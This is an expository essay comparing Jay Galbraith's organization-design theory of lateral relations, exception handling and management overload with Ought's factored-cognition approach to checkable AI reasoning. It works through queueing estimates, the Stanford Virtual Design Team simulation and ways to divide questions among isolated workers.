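# Lateral relations in organization design and in factored cognition: liaison roles, task forces and matrix structures

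## Hierarchy, exceptions and bounded workers

In the study of organizations, a lateral relation is a joint decision process that cuts across lines of authority. Two departments use one when they settle a shared problem themselves instead of taking it to their common boss. Lateral relations range from a phone call between two managers to a matrix structure, where some people answer to two superiors. Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist who studied Boeing in the late 1960s, worked out why firms come to need them.

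Factored cognition is an approach from AI research that solves a large problem by dividing it into small questions. Each question goes to a separate worker, a person or an AI model, who sees little else. Ought, a non-profit research group, described the idea in 2018 as a way to build AI systems whose reasoning people could check step by step.

Organization design and factored cognition both start from the observation that one mind can take in only a limited amount of information, and both respond by dividing the work. People working on different parts of a task can talk to one another in a firm, but Ought's design deliberately prevents this. Whether factored cognition could borrow some of the firm's lateral relations depends on the benefits and drawbacks of that isolation.

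### The limits of one mind

Galbraith took the idea of limited minds from Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. In his prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon listed what the classical economic model of choice requires of decision makers: knowledge of every alternative and its consequences, certainty about how they will value the results, and a single scale for comparing them. Nobody running a business has all this. People settle for the first option that meets their standard, which Simon called satisficing, and they replace a vague overall goal with a concrete subgoal whose progress they can measure. They also split decisions among specialists and coordinate the work through communication and authority. Simon thought large organizations make sense only as a way to cope with the limits on what people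 can comprehend and compute.

The idea grew out of a dispute over playground spending that Simon observed in 1934–35, while studying public recreation in Milwaukee. The school board and the public works department ran the program jointly. Their two heads agreed on its purpose, and neither seemed to be seeking more power, yet they fought constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. In textbook economics, they should have compared the return on the last dollar spent on each, but they had no way to measure it. The public works head saw a playground as green space in a gray city, while the recreation head saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance, and each judged spending by their own subgoal. Years later, Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, gave executives a written business case and asked them to identify the company's main problem. Sales and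 accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. The executives had nothing to gain from their answers, which suggests that a narrow job limits what people notice even when they aren't protecting their own departments.

Attention is the scarce resource here. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien credit Simon's 1947 work with the view that a key function of an organization is to direct its managers' attention.

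Dividing work among specialists eases the load on each of them but adds the work of coordinating them. Galbraith's *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* (1968) described organization design as a balance between the benefits of specialization and the costs of coordination. As a firm divides its task more finely, people do each part better, but the parts become harder to fit together because there are more units and more connections between them. Boeing's commercial aircraft division passed its work through six functions: product design, process design, materials acquisition, fabrication, assembly and testing. These form fifteen pairs, and any pair may need to agree on something.

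Galbraith illustrates the problem with a dispatcher in a machine shop, who decides which waiting job goes next on a free machine. The dispatcher starts a long job. An hour later an urgent order arrives from another department, so the long job has to come off the machine and be set up again later. Had the dispatcher known about the urgent order, he or she would have run a 45-minute job instead. The decision was sensible given the information the dispatcher had. But specialists depend on far more people than they can keep up with, and calling every department before loading each machine would leave the dispatcher little time to load them.

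### Rules, referral and goals

Firms must coordinate people who cannot all talk to each other. Galbraith (1974) argued in *Organization Design* that an organization's form must give it enough capacity to handle the information its task generates. This became known as the information-processing view. The key variable is task uncertainty, the gap between the information people need to do a task and the information they have before they start. The Boeing unit building the new 747 faced more uncertainty than the unit building the established 707. Galbraith described three basic means of coordination, which firms add one on top of another as uncertainty grows.

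An invented case illustrates all three. A factory builds airliners in Boeing's six stages. After fabrication has made several hundred copies of a wing bracket, the test engineers find that it cracks under vibration, and the designer wants a thicker one.

Rules are the way to coordinate that takes the least effort. If managers decide in advance what everyone should do in a given situation, people can act consistently without communicating. Suppose the factory's rule for design changes has the designer issue a new drawing, fabrication switch over at the next batch, and assembly use up the old parts. This works well for a new surface finish, but with the bracket it means that assembly goes on fitting parts that crack. The managers can write a better rule afterwards, but a rule covers only what its writers foresaw, and much of what happens on an uncertain task is unforeseen.

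The bracket is now an exception, a situation that existing rules and plans do not settle, so someone has to decide it. Galbraith's second means is hierarchical referral, in which people pass the exception up to the lowest superior shared by everyone it affects. Thicker brackets need new tooling, different plate, longer fasteners and a repeat of the load test. The head of product design has authority over none of these, so the exception goes to the general manager of the program, the lowest person with authority over them all, who can weigh scrapping the old brackets against a delay and choose for everybody. The others follow that choice because of a feature of the employment contract that Simon had analyzed: employees agree in advance to follow instructions within some range, which lets the employer put off choosing until the facts are known. The fabrication supervisor will scrap several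 hundred brackets on the general manager's instruction without negotiating a new agreement.

Referral works well while exceptions are rare. A program with a new wing, new engines and new suppliers produces them every day, and they all go to the same few managers. Once exceptions arrive faster than those managers can decide them, the hierarchy is overloaded. While the bracket decision waits, fabrication keeps making the old ones. Each exception also reaches the top as a summary by someone who saw one side of it, so a hurried general manager may decide badly.

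Goals, the third means, reduce the number of questions that groups have to pass on. The general manager sets what each group must deliver, such as a bracket that fits a certain space, stays under a certain weight and arrives by a certain date, and the group decides how to do it within those limits. If the thicker bracket still meets the space and weight limits, the designer can go ahead without telling assembly. But if it is two millimeters too deep, or the plate takes eight weeks to arrive and the bracket is due in four, the targets have to change. Because other groups have planned around those targets, resetting them is another exception for the general manager, and a bigger one than the original bracket question.

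Boeing ran the 707 and 727 programs largely by goals. Galbraith reported in 1968 that planners set due dates for the whole sequence and the functions made most of their decisions locally, within those dates. The schedules had slack, so a group could usually absorb a surprise. After 1964, airlines wanted jets as fast as Boeing could build them, and every delay cost sales. Boeing took slack out of the schedules, but the work stayed as uncertain as before, so the functional organization became vulnerable to disruption. This is one company before and after a change in its market, so the case illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it. It does show that goals can coordinate work under a good deal of uncertainty if the targets are loose.

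All three means leave the hardest cases to the same person. Rules and goals handle the exceptions that people could anticipate or contain within one group, and those that remain tend to cross several groups. Lateral relations are one remedy for this problem.

### Factored cognition

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look things up and weigh a few considerations, but you could not learn enough physics to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry. You could do much more if, during those 15 minutes, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Each copy could then have 100 assistants of its own, making 10,000 at the second level, and so on for further levels. Ought wanted to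 know which problems this arrangement still could not solve.

In a talk that May, Ought (2018) described a version that real people could operate. Each question gets a workspace, where one worker tries to make progress on it. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker with the same options, which produces a tree of questions and answers. Each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the sub-questions, and this limits the size of the tree. Each worker gets a short time, for instance 15 minutes. Workspaces are isolated from each other, except for the question that comes in and the answers that come back.

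Multiplying two large numbers is easy to divide among workers. The top worker splits the problem into smaller multiplications, sends those out and adds up the results. Roughly estimating an unknown quantity works similarly, with workers finding upper and lower bounds for its components. For harder problems, the top worker may not know how to divide the question, and can use part of the budget to ask what approach to take before asking anyone to carry it out.

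Ought also described the design more formally, using a human policy and a transition function. A context is a frozen copy of a workspace. The human policy maps each context to an action, and the transition function takes a context and an action and returns a set of new contexts. When a worker asks a sub-question, for example, the function returns one context for the parent's workspace, now with a reference to the pending sub-question, and another for the child's fresh workspace. Ought treats the human policy as stateless, meaning that the action depends only on the context and not on anything the worker remembers from earlier. If an identical context turns up again, the system can reuse the recorded action without asking a worker.

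Each workspace goes to a new worker for only fifteen minutes, to keep the workers stateless. Someone who spends a month on a problem builds up hunches, half-remembered facts and commitments that no record contains, and an outsider who wants to understand the final answer cannot recover them. The time limit and the change of workers prevent this hidden state from accumulating, so anything that influences a later step has to pass through a written question or answer that a checker can read.

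Ought wanted this because it was worried about how developers train AI. The usual method rewards a system for good results without observing how it reaches them. Ought argued that alignment, roughly whether a system is trying to do what people want, is a property of that hidden decision process. It proposed to record people reasoning in small, explicit steps and then train models to imitate those steps. The 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* draws the same contrast between process-based systems, where people supervise the reasoning, and outcome-based systems, where they supervise the final result. Under process supervision, a bad outcome would have to come from a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee". A checker can approve each step separately and still miss an error in how the steps fit together.

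Ought left open whether short, isolated contributions can add up to difficult thinking. A tree of workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, so where it fails, the cause is that workers could not come up with the right program through short tasks. In 2018, the hardest case looked to be a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, because a reader who gets that far has spent weeks building up concepts, while each worker in the tree has only a short time. The early evidence was thin. In a progress update that December, Ought (2018) reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments, split evenly between Mosaic, an app for the branching design, and Relay, where participants took turns on a single shared workspace.

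Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, proposed the idealized, unlimited version of the tree, called HCH for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the machine, so copies consult copies without limit.

### The parent as an overloaded manager

In such a tree, the top question would be what the factory should do about the cracked bracket. The worker who receives it, called the parent, sends out one sub-question for each of the six stages. The materials worker finds that plate of the right thickness comes only in a harder alloy, while the fabrication worker estimates machining hours for the old alloy. Both answers are competent, but they don't fit together because the estimate is for the wrong alloy. In a real factory, the buyer would call the fabrication shop.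 In the tree, the materials worker can only mention the harder alloy in the answer. The parent then has to realize that the change affects machining and use more of the budget on a second fabrication question, which goes to a new worker who starts from scratch.

In Galbraith's terms, this is hierarchical referral, with the parent as the two workers' lowest shared superior. The other basic means also have counterparts, since standing instructions to all workers serve as rules and a sub-question with a budget works much like a goal. A parent with too many interdependent children is therefore overloaded in the same way as Galbraith's manager, except that its children cannot communicate directly with one another.

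The number of children affects the parent's workload less than how much their answers depend on each other. If a hundred workers each multiply a pair of numbers, the parent only has to add the results, but combining six answers that all bear on one another can take the parent's full 15 minutes. Ought's definition specifies "mostly independent tasks", so the approach depends heavily on how often difficult problems can be divided that way. Some may seem to be divisible until the answers come back.

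A parent has one advantage over a manager, which is that it can delegate the comparison of answers to further workers as long as the budget lasts. Ought was not very worried about trees that took a lot of work, because it expected machine learning eventually to imitate them with little computation. But someone still has to suspect that alloy and machining hours are related. A general manager with twenty years in aircraft would suspect it at once, but a worker who first saw the problem ten minutes ago may not. Even with the whole case to read, Simon and Dearborn's executives saw little beyond their own part of it.

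Letting the child workers talk to each other would relieve the parent but make their work harder to check. If the materials worker called the fabrication worker, the estimate of machining hours would change for a reason that appears in neither the question nor the materials answer. The checker couldn't see where the new number came from unless the system recorded the call and showed it as an input.

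## Estimating when a hierarchy will overload

Galbraith explained why a hierarchy overloads, but not at what point. Levitt and Kunz (2002), in *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, complained that his advice was neither quantitative nor specific enough for a manager to act on. A designer can still make a rough estimate from how many exceptions people raise in a day, who has to decide each one, and how many that person can decide in a day. In a working organization, two weeks of notes would supply most of this. Each time the rules leave a question open, someone writes down whom it affects and how long the decision took. The person who has to decide is the lowest superior those people share on the organization chart.

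### Counting the cases at each level

An example hierarchy has 64 workers and four direct reports per manager, so it has 16 first-line managers, four middle managers and one top manager. Every worker raises one exception a day, each involving one colleague picked at random from the other 63.

Three of those colleagues have the same first-line manager as the worker who raised the problem, and that manager can settle it. Another 12 have a different first-line manager but the same middle manager. The remaining 48 are in other branches and share only the top manager with the worker. So 48 out of 63 exceptions, or 76%, go to the top manager.

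| Level | Managers | Colleagues who first share a superior here | Cases a day, whole level | Cases a day, each manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line | 16 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 4 | 12 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Top | 1 | 48 | 48.8 | 48.8 |

A first-line manager in this tree sees a case about once a week, while the top manager gets 49 a day, or one every ten minutes. If the top manager can decide 20 cases a day, overload begins when each worker raises 20 ÷ 48.8 = 0.41 exceptions a day, or about two a week.

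Growth makes this worse. With 256 workers and one more layer of management, each worker shares only the top manager with 192 of their 255 colleagues. That is still about three-quarters, but there are four times as many exceptions, so the top manager gets 193 a day. Exceptions that involve more people, such as the cracked wing bracket, which affected at least four groups, also go further up the hierarchy. In the 64-worker organization, if each exception affects two random colleagues instead of one, all three people share a middle manager only about 5% of the time, so the top manager gets 61 of the 64 exceptions.

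The random choice of colleague is the least realistic part of the example, since firms try to put people who depend on each other under the same manager. If grouping leaves only 5% of cases for the top manager, that manager's load falls from 49 cases a day to 3.2, but lower managers still have to decide the other 61. If these are spread evenly over the first-line managers, each gets fewer than four. If they all cross first-line groups, each middle manager gets 15. A designer therefore has to compare load with capacity for every manager, not just the one at the top.

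### Delay before the limit

A capacity of 20 cases a day might suggest that a load of 19 is safe. It isn't, because exceptions arrive unevenly. A manager with nothing to decide on Monday morning can't save the idle hour for the afternoon, when six cases come in together. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay:

delay = 1 / (capacity − load)

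Capacity and load are in cases per day. The delay is in days and includes the wait and the time the manager spends on the decision.

| Load (cases a day) | Average delay, in days | In an eight-hour day | Average number of cases in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 29 minutes | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 48 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 4 hours | 9 |
| 19.5 | 2 | 16 hours | 39 |

The formula follows from how often the queue grows and shrinks. Once the queue is steady, it grows from eight cases to nine as often as it shrinks from nine to eight. It grows when a case arrives and shrinks when the manager decides one, so a queue of nine is load ÷ capacity times as likely as a queue of eight. The same ratio holds at every length. With a load of 18 cases a day and a capacity of 20, the ratio is 0.9 and the manager has an average of nine cases in hand. A new case waits for those nine decisions and its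 own, and ten decisions at a twentieth of a day each take half a day.

This arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Most decisions are quick and a few are very long. If all of them took the same time, the wait before a decision starts would be half as long, though it would still shoot up near the limit.
- One person makes the decisions, one at a time. The order changes who waits but not the average, unless the manager picks out the quick cases.
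- Nobody gives up waiting, and a decided case never comes back.

If a single design change sets off five exceptions at once, delays are longer than the formula gives. Once the load exceeds capacity, the delay has no steady average. If 49 cases arrive each day and 20 are decided, the backlog grows by 29 a day. After a five-day week, 145 cases are waiting, which is more than seven days' work.

Levitt and Kunz observed that experienced managers extrapolate in a straight line from past projects, and so underestimate how much coordination a compressed schedule will need. The formula shows one way such estimates go wrong, since raising the load from 10 to 18 increases the number of cases by 80% but makes the delay five times as long.

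*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) had already treated an organization as a set of queues. It modeled people and machines as processors that each need time for a task, and compared hierarchies and markets partly by the delay in processing tasks and the number of messages needed to assign them. The model allowed for tasks that feed into later ones and tasks that compete for the same processor, but left out tasks that keep changing each other while people are working on both. The queueing formula leaves them out too. On the airliner program, for example, a decision about the bracket's thickness could reopen the previous week's decision about the fasteners.

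### Simulating the backlog

A group at Stanford built a simulation, the Virtual Design Team, that drops some of these assumptions. They were trying to turn Galbraith's theory into a program that a project manager could run before committing to an organization chart. *The "Virtual Design Team"* (Jin, Levitt and colleagues, 1994) describes how it works. The user enters the project's activities, the people and their skills, who supervises whom, and which communication tools they have. Each time a simulated subteam finishes a piece of work, the program draws a random number to decide whether the work has failed. Failure is more likely if the work is complex or the subteam's skills don't match it.

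A failure produces an exception, which goes to a manager. How far up it goes depends on how centralized the user has made the project. The manager then tells the subteam to redo the work, correct it or continue regardless. Each manager chooses items from an in-tray using rules based on limited field observations. The manager goes by the sender's priority half the time and by waiting time, weighted by priority, a fifth of the time. The manager takes the top item another fifth of the time and chooses at random the remaining tenth.

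If no decision comes back within a set time, a simulated subteam ignores the failure and starts on its next task, a rule that Jin and colleagues called "delegation by default". In a real office, too, a backlog can look manageable because people have stopped waiting for answers and are leaving faults uncorrected. The program therefore reports the share of exceptions that were ignored along with the project's length and cost, and a designer should count ignored exceptions too.

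Levitt and Kunz described how the problem then makes itself worse. Engineers who get no answer make their own best guess, and the resulting parts don't fit together, which leads to new questions for the same overworked manager. The queueing formula requires the load to be independent of the delay, and this is no longer true. A manager who gets 18 cases a day and can decide 20 could become overloaded after one bad week, even though the project is no harder than before.

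A project that hasn't started has no exceptions to count, so the Stanford group estimated them from a chart that matches the product's requirements with the engineering solutions meant to satisfy them. Where one solution affects several requirements, the activities behind it are likely to interfere with each other, and the people responsible will need to talk. The group used the chart to predict how often each activity would require checking and communication.

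Levitt, Christiansen and colleagues (1994), in *The Virtual Design Team*, reported tests of the simulation's predictions on three large industrial facilities. The predictions matched those of organization theory and experienced project managers on the direction of the effects. In Jin and colleagues' simulation of a refinery project, giving the designers voice mail shortened the project from 182 working days to 174, averaged over three runs.

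They also varied the centralization of a project to design a subsea oil module. In theory, a more centralized project takes longer because senior managers see more of the whole and so order more rework, and subteams wait longer for their decisions. With more centralization, the simulated project took 4% longer, while the real project manager expected 17%. The researchers accepted this as the right order of magnitude and noted that they hadn't yet calibrated the model's quantities. A fourfold difference is large for someone setting a delivery date, and the manager's expectation could itself have been wrong.

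The Stanford group's most striking result came from a defense contractor that was adapting a missile launch vehicle, first developed for the Navy, to carry commercial satellites. The Navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, but commercial customers wanted delivery within a year. Three months into the project, the group modeled the two largest of the project's five development teams. The models showed no problems in the structures team but a severe backlog in the avionics team, where a subteam of three engineers was supporting a new outside supplier of cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that connect the electronics.

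The company had outsourced the harnesses to save money, but Levitt and Kunz reported that on such a short schedule, supporting the supplier would take about ten times as much effort as supporting the old in-house group. In the simulation, the subteam's backlog exceeded 50 working days at times and delayed the launch by about four months. Raising the subteam from three engineers to five, with better skills, reduced the simulated delay and the risk of faults at little extra cost. The company's project leaders declined to act on an experimental tool's advice midway through the project. The rocket launched four months late, within a few days of the predicted date, and went out of control, so the safety officer destroyed it. The company's analysis of the flight data pointed to a cable harness that ran too close to a heat source.

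This result is impressive, but it comes from one project, and the account is by the model's developers, whose software was later used by companies on more than 100 projects. A misrouted cable can also have causes other than an engineer's backlog. In the 64-worker example the trouble was all at the top, but here the bottleneck was three engineers well down the hierarchy, whose load came mostly from dealing with an outside firm. Coordination takes time from whoever does it, so settling a problem laterally can overload a specialist, just as referring it upward can overload a manager.

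The simulation covers a narrower range of work than Galbraith's theory. *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* reports that the first two versions assumed that everyone on a project had the same goals and did complex but routine design work. It introduced a third version that allowed for conflicting goals and less routine tasks. Levitt and Kunz still excluded novel research projects and projects with serious conflicts over goals or values. In *The Virtual Design Team*, a retrospective on 20 years of the program, Levitt (2012) described its target as large, "semi-routine" projects on fast schedules. The limited coverage of unfamiliar work is a problem because exceptions are most common there and designers have the least basis for estimating their number in advance.

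### Matching capacity to need

If uncertain work produces more exceptions than rules can handle, units with such work should coordinate differently from units with routine work, even within one organization. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, studied 120 work units in an employment-security agency, a public body that deals with unemployment and job placement. They sorted the units by how difficult and varied their tasks were, and derived three basic forms, called systematized, service and group.

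Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, asked what determines how people coordinate. They arranged the methods on a scale from impersonal ones such as rules, through personal contact, to group meetings. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, summarize the study as finding that units relied less on rules and more on personal exchanges and meetings when their work was less routine or when people depended more on one another's work.

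Galbraith's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that overloaded managers caused the shift. A unit might hold meetings because its questions need discussion, even if its manager has time to spare. We also can't tell from a change in how people coordinate whether they perform better as a result.

A later study of patient care, *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups*, did measure performance. It found that team meetings, employees whose job was to connect departments, and routines all improved performance by strengthening communication and relationships among the staff. The theory predicts this effect for meetings, but the finding that routines improved interaction rather than replacing it complicates the idea that meetings take over where rules stop working. A designer who expects more exceptions should therefore be slow to discard existing procedures, because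 people may be relying on them to know whom to talk to and about what.

Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, drew general advice from the research of the time. Their central concept was congruence, or fit, between an organization's capacity to process information and its need to do so. They expected that several structures would be feasible in a given situation and that the organization could choose among them. The paper is a review, so its support for the idea of fit depends on the quality of the studies it reviewed.

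A firm can have too little capacity for handling exceptions, or more than it needs. The top manager who gets 49 cases a day and can decide 20 has too little. With 3.2 cases a day, the same manager spends 16% of the available time on exceptions, and a standing committee to share the work would mostly waste its members' time. Estimating the load is useful partly because it can show that a firm doesn't need to change its hierarchy.

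### Exceptions without an agreed question

We have so far treated an exception as a question that needs an answer, but Daft and Lengel objected that managers often don't know what question to ask. They distinguished uncertainty, the absence of information, from equivocality, in which people interpret the same situation in several conflicting ways. Their example of uncertainty was the game of twenty questions. A player who doesn't know what the object is can ask whether it is an animal, and each yes or no narrows the possibilities. To create equivocality, the experimenter would have to give the players contradictory instructions or leave them to invent the game.

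More formally, they described a situation as a space of variables. Uncertainty is not knowing the value of a variable, and equivocality is not knowing whether the variable belongs in the space at all. A firm whose clerks are leaving can survey them to find out why. A firm considering whether to buy another company can collect data for months without learning whether the two belong together, because its managers first have to agree on what they want from the purchase, and more data may even add to their confusion.

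Suppose the bracket had failed its vibration test and the factory's engineers disagreed about why. The test engineers think the part is too weak, the designer thinks the test is harsher than any real flight, and fabrication suspects a bad batch of metal. Each group can send the general manager accurate figures that support its view. A faster reporting system would deliver more figures, but the general manager would still not know whether to change the bracket, the test or the supplier. Simon's two officials in Milwaukee were in a similar position because they disagreed about what a playground is for.

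Daft and Lengel explained the finding about rules and meetings differently. On the information-processing view, people turn to meetings because meetings can handle more information than rules. Daft and Lengel thought that meetings were a poor way to pass on large amounts of data, and that their advantage was that they let people with different outlooks reach a common judgment. They ranked media by richness, the ability to change someone's understanding within a given time. Face-to-face conversation ranked first because it allows immediate correction and carries tone and gesture, followed by telephone calls, personal letters, impersonal documents and then tables of numbers. Measuring coordination by counting letters and calls, as much earlier research had done, would miss this difference.

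Daft and Lengel also proposed a way to predict whether a firm's problem will be uncertainty or equivocality. Uncertainty between two departments grows with how much they depend on each other, and equivocality grows with how different they are in training, goals and vocabulary. Industrial and mechanical engineers who depend heavily on each other can coordinate through schedules and shared databases, because both groups interpret them the same way. A scientist and a lawyer may need to talk even if they seldom work together. Daft and Lengel called their ranking of coordination methods tentative and said nobody had tested it directly, although it agreed with earlier findings.

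The Virtual Design Team can't settle the question, because it doesn't model the content of the work. It represents a message as a quantity of work with a priority, and treats the message as resolved once a manager has processed it. It would therefore count a meeting as good coordination if everyone attended, even if they all left with different ideas of the problem.

The objection affects the estimate because it means that some cases take longer than others. A capacity of 20 cases a day allows 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If one case in ten involves a dispute about what the problem is and takes two hours to discuss, the average rises to about 34 minutes and capacity drops to about 14 a day. In the 64-worker example, overload would then begin at 0.29 exceptions per worker instead of 0.41. Misunderstandings also add to the load. If the manager answers the wrong question one time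 in five and each of those cases comes back, 16 new cases a day produce a load of 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20, the manager's entire original capacity.

So for each exception, a designer should also note whether the people involved would describe the problem in the same way. If they would, faster reports or an assistant may be enough to clear the backlog. Otherwise they need to talk to each other, and the general manager's office may be a poor place for that if none of them can stay long. A parent in factored cognition can have the same problem, although its limit is a fixed budget of minutes or tokens instead of a daily rate. Two children may give incompatible answers because they understood a word in the question differently, and further sub-questions in the same wording would use up the budget without revealing the misunderstanding.

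## Choosing between lateral relations and other remedies

In the 64-worker example, the top manager gets 49 exceptions a day and can decide 20. Galbraith's 1974 article offered four remedies for a firm in this position. Slack and self-contained units reduce the number of exceptions referred upward, while vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the number the firm can decide. By the queueing formula, any one of these remedies used alone would need a large effect to bring the top manager's average delay down to two hours.

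| Remedy | What it changes | Change needed | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Exceptions each worker raises | From 1 a day to 0.33 | Time, money, stock or quality |
| Self-contained units | Share of exceptions that reach the top | From 76% to 25% | Less specialization |
| Vertical information system | Manager's time for each decision | From 24 minutes to 9 | Clerks, computers and assistants |
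| Lateral relations | Cases that people settle lower down | From none to 33 a day | Time of everyone involved |

Most firms would combine several remedies, since few could cut exceptions by two-thirds through slack alone.

### What each remedy costs

Galbraith's example of slack is the job shop, a factory that makes parts to order on shared machines. If it promised every customer the earliest possible date, each breakdown would force someone to reschedule all the jobs behind it. Job shops instead quote delivery times long enough that their planners can handle the scheduling. If a job takes four days and the customer expects it in fifteen, a machine can break on the second day without anyone having to decide anything. Customers wait longer as a result, so this works best where the delay matters little to them or competitors are no faster.

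In 1968, Galbraith drew on a study by John Rockart to describe clinics that faced the same choice. New patients needed several specialists, and nobody knew which ones until a doctor had examined the patient. A rural clinic scheduled nothing in advance and let patients queue, which kept its doctors fully occupied. Nearby hotels were cheap, and people treated the visit almost as a vacation. Patients in a large city had other uses for their time, so a clinic there could not rely on queues.

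Self-contained units remove the need to share resources. Suppose a professional firm serves three client groups, each of which needs a third of a programmer. If the firm is organized by skill, it hires one programmer, and someone must decide whose work comes first when two groups want the same afternoon. If it forms a separate unit for each client group, no one has to make that decision. But no unit has enough work for a full-time programmer, so the other professionals write their own programs. The firm may also need three small computers instead of one large one. It can limit these losses by keeping its most expensive resources central and dividing the rest among the units.

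Boeing could have reorganized the 747 program this way, with separate units for the wing, tail and body, each with a smaller scheduling problem. It kept its functional departments because it judged that the gains from specialization outweighed the extra cost of coordination. Galbraith cited some evidence for this view from a study by Marquis and Straight, in which functional organizations achieved better technical performance than project organizations.

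Instead, Boeing paid for a vertical information system, which collects facts from across the firm for the people who make its plans. The system used a scheduling model similar to PERT, which maps how tasks depend on one another. Such a system has to cover enough departments to reveal conflicts between them. People also have to update it often enough to keep the plan usable, and plans go out of date faster when the work is more uncertain.

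One clinic put 20 people in a central office to schedule patients from lists of every doctor's free time. The schedule soon went out of date because patients missed appointments and doctors were called away. Doctors lost 15 minutes a day and patients waited half an hour per appointment. The clinic switched to a continuously updated system, which cost about $75,000 a year more. This remedy suits a firm that needs its specialists, can't tolerate much slack and can express its problems in figures that everyone interprets the same way.

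Lateral relations move a decision down to the people who have the information, while leaving the departments as they are. The designer and the fabrication supervisor can agree on a new bracket without waiting for the general manager, but doing so takes up their own time. If 33 cases a day each take two people 24 minutes, the total is 26 hours of staff time, or about 5% of the 64 workers' combined working day. If each takes three people an hour, the total is 99 hours, or 19%. More elaborate devices put a growing share of managers into coordinating roles. Two departments may also agree on something that suits them both but burdens a third, which a general manager would have been better placed to notice.

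### Slack by default

Galbraith argued that a firm facing more uncertainty must adopt at least one of the four remedies, and that a firm which chooses none will get slack anyway. Questions go unanswered, so the work comes in late, over budget or below standard. This lower performance reduces the load to what the firm can handle. A job shop that promises five days and takes fifteen is as slow as one that quotes fifteen, but it neither chose the delay nor told its customers to expect it.

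The list of four remedies is incomplete. Any remedy for overload must lower the load or raise the capacity, but there can be more than two ways to do each. Galbraith himself mentioned a fifth option, acting on the environment through long-term contracts, alliances and similar moves. For example, the airliner factory could pay a supplier to keep thick plate in stock. Galbraith thought firms should compare the cost of such moves with the cost of the other four.

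One of his clinics had tried another remedy that is hard to categorize. It mailed new patients a long questionnaire about their symptoms, hoping to learn before they arrived which doctors they would need. This made the task less uncertain without lowering a standard or regrouping the staff. Levitt and Kunz's summary of Galbraith's remedies lists decentralized decision-making as a way to reduce the load and leaves out slack, so the categories are not the only natural way to sort the options.

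The claim about default slack has a different weakness, in that it can be made to fit any result. Almost every large project is late, expensive or disappointing in some respect, so if any shortfall counts as slack, almost any firm that chose no remedy will seem to confirm the claim. If such a firm finishes on time, a defender can say that its engineers must have coordinated by phone, which is a lateral relation. To test the claim, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which remedies count, how to measure them and what kind of shortfall to expect without them.

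Galbraith and Donald Marquis studied 32 research and development projects for NASA and the Department of Defense, using regression to relate cost and schedule overruns to project features. They treated the use of PERT as a sign of an information system, a project organization as a sign of self-containment, and heavy subcontracting as a sign of a large coordination task. They also noted whether the contractor had won the work by competitive bidding, since a contractor without rivals could build slack into its estimates.

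In the interim results, functional organizations with heavy subcontracting and no PERT were the most likely to overrun, as the claim predicts. The t-statistic was 2.04, close to the usual threshold of about 2. Competitively bid projects also overran more often, but with a t-statistic of 1.02, which could easily be chance. The strongest result, with a t-statistic of −2.50, was that project organizations with heavy subcontracting and no PERT did best, and Galbraith had no obvious explanation for it. The analysis is weak evidence because it used eight explanatory variables and only 32 projects.

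The Stanford group's forecast for the launch vehicle was a stronger test, because an on-time launch would have proved it wrong. The forecast supports the idea that overload leads to delays, but it does not test whether there are only four remedies.

### The same remedies in a decomposition tree

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Galbraith's framework to teams of AI agents. It compares an agent's limited context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) to the limits on human attention. It concludes that designers should make such teams reliable through their organization rather than the training of individual agents. The comparison is useful, but the conclusion goes too far, since a more capable agent can also decide more cases. Each remedy other than lateral relations has a counterpart in factored cognition.

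Slack is a larger budget or a lower standard. For example, the parent could ask for machining hours only to the nearest hundred, and the choice of alloy might then not matter. A larger budget should go to more workers rather than longer shifts, because longer shifts would let hidden state build up. In factored cognition, default slack falls entirely on the quality of the answer, because a tree with a fixed budget can't run late or overspend. A parent who runs out of budget may combine six incompatible answers into a confident reply, which is harder to spot than a missed deadline.

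The counterpart of a vertical information system is a structured report, in which each child gives its answer and states its assumptions in fixed fields, such as alloy, thickness and delivery date. If the parent sees "old alloy" in one report and "harder alloy" in another, it can ask again. All information still passes through written answers, so a checker can follow it. But whoever designs the form has to know that the alloy matters, and each extra field takes the parent time to read.

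Self-containment means dividing the question differently. In the bracket example, the parent gave each child one stage of production, but it could have given each child one solution. One child would plan a thicker bracket from materials to testing, and another would look for a way to stiffen the existing one. The child that picks the alloy would then also estimate the machining. The drawback is the same as when the firm lost its programmer, since a worker with 15 minutes now has to cover six specialties. A good division keeps related decisions together without making any worker's share too large, and two recent papers propose ways to find one.

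### Finding where to cut

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, start with the constraints between decisions. They express a task as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and constraints that rule out some combinations. They then draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two that share a constraint. A simplified version of the bracket problem has five lines:

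- thickness and alloy, because plate of the right thickness comes only in a harder alloy
- alloy and machining hours
- machining hours and delivery date
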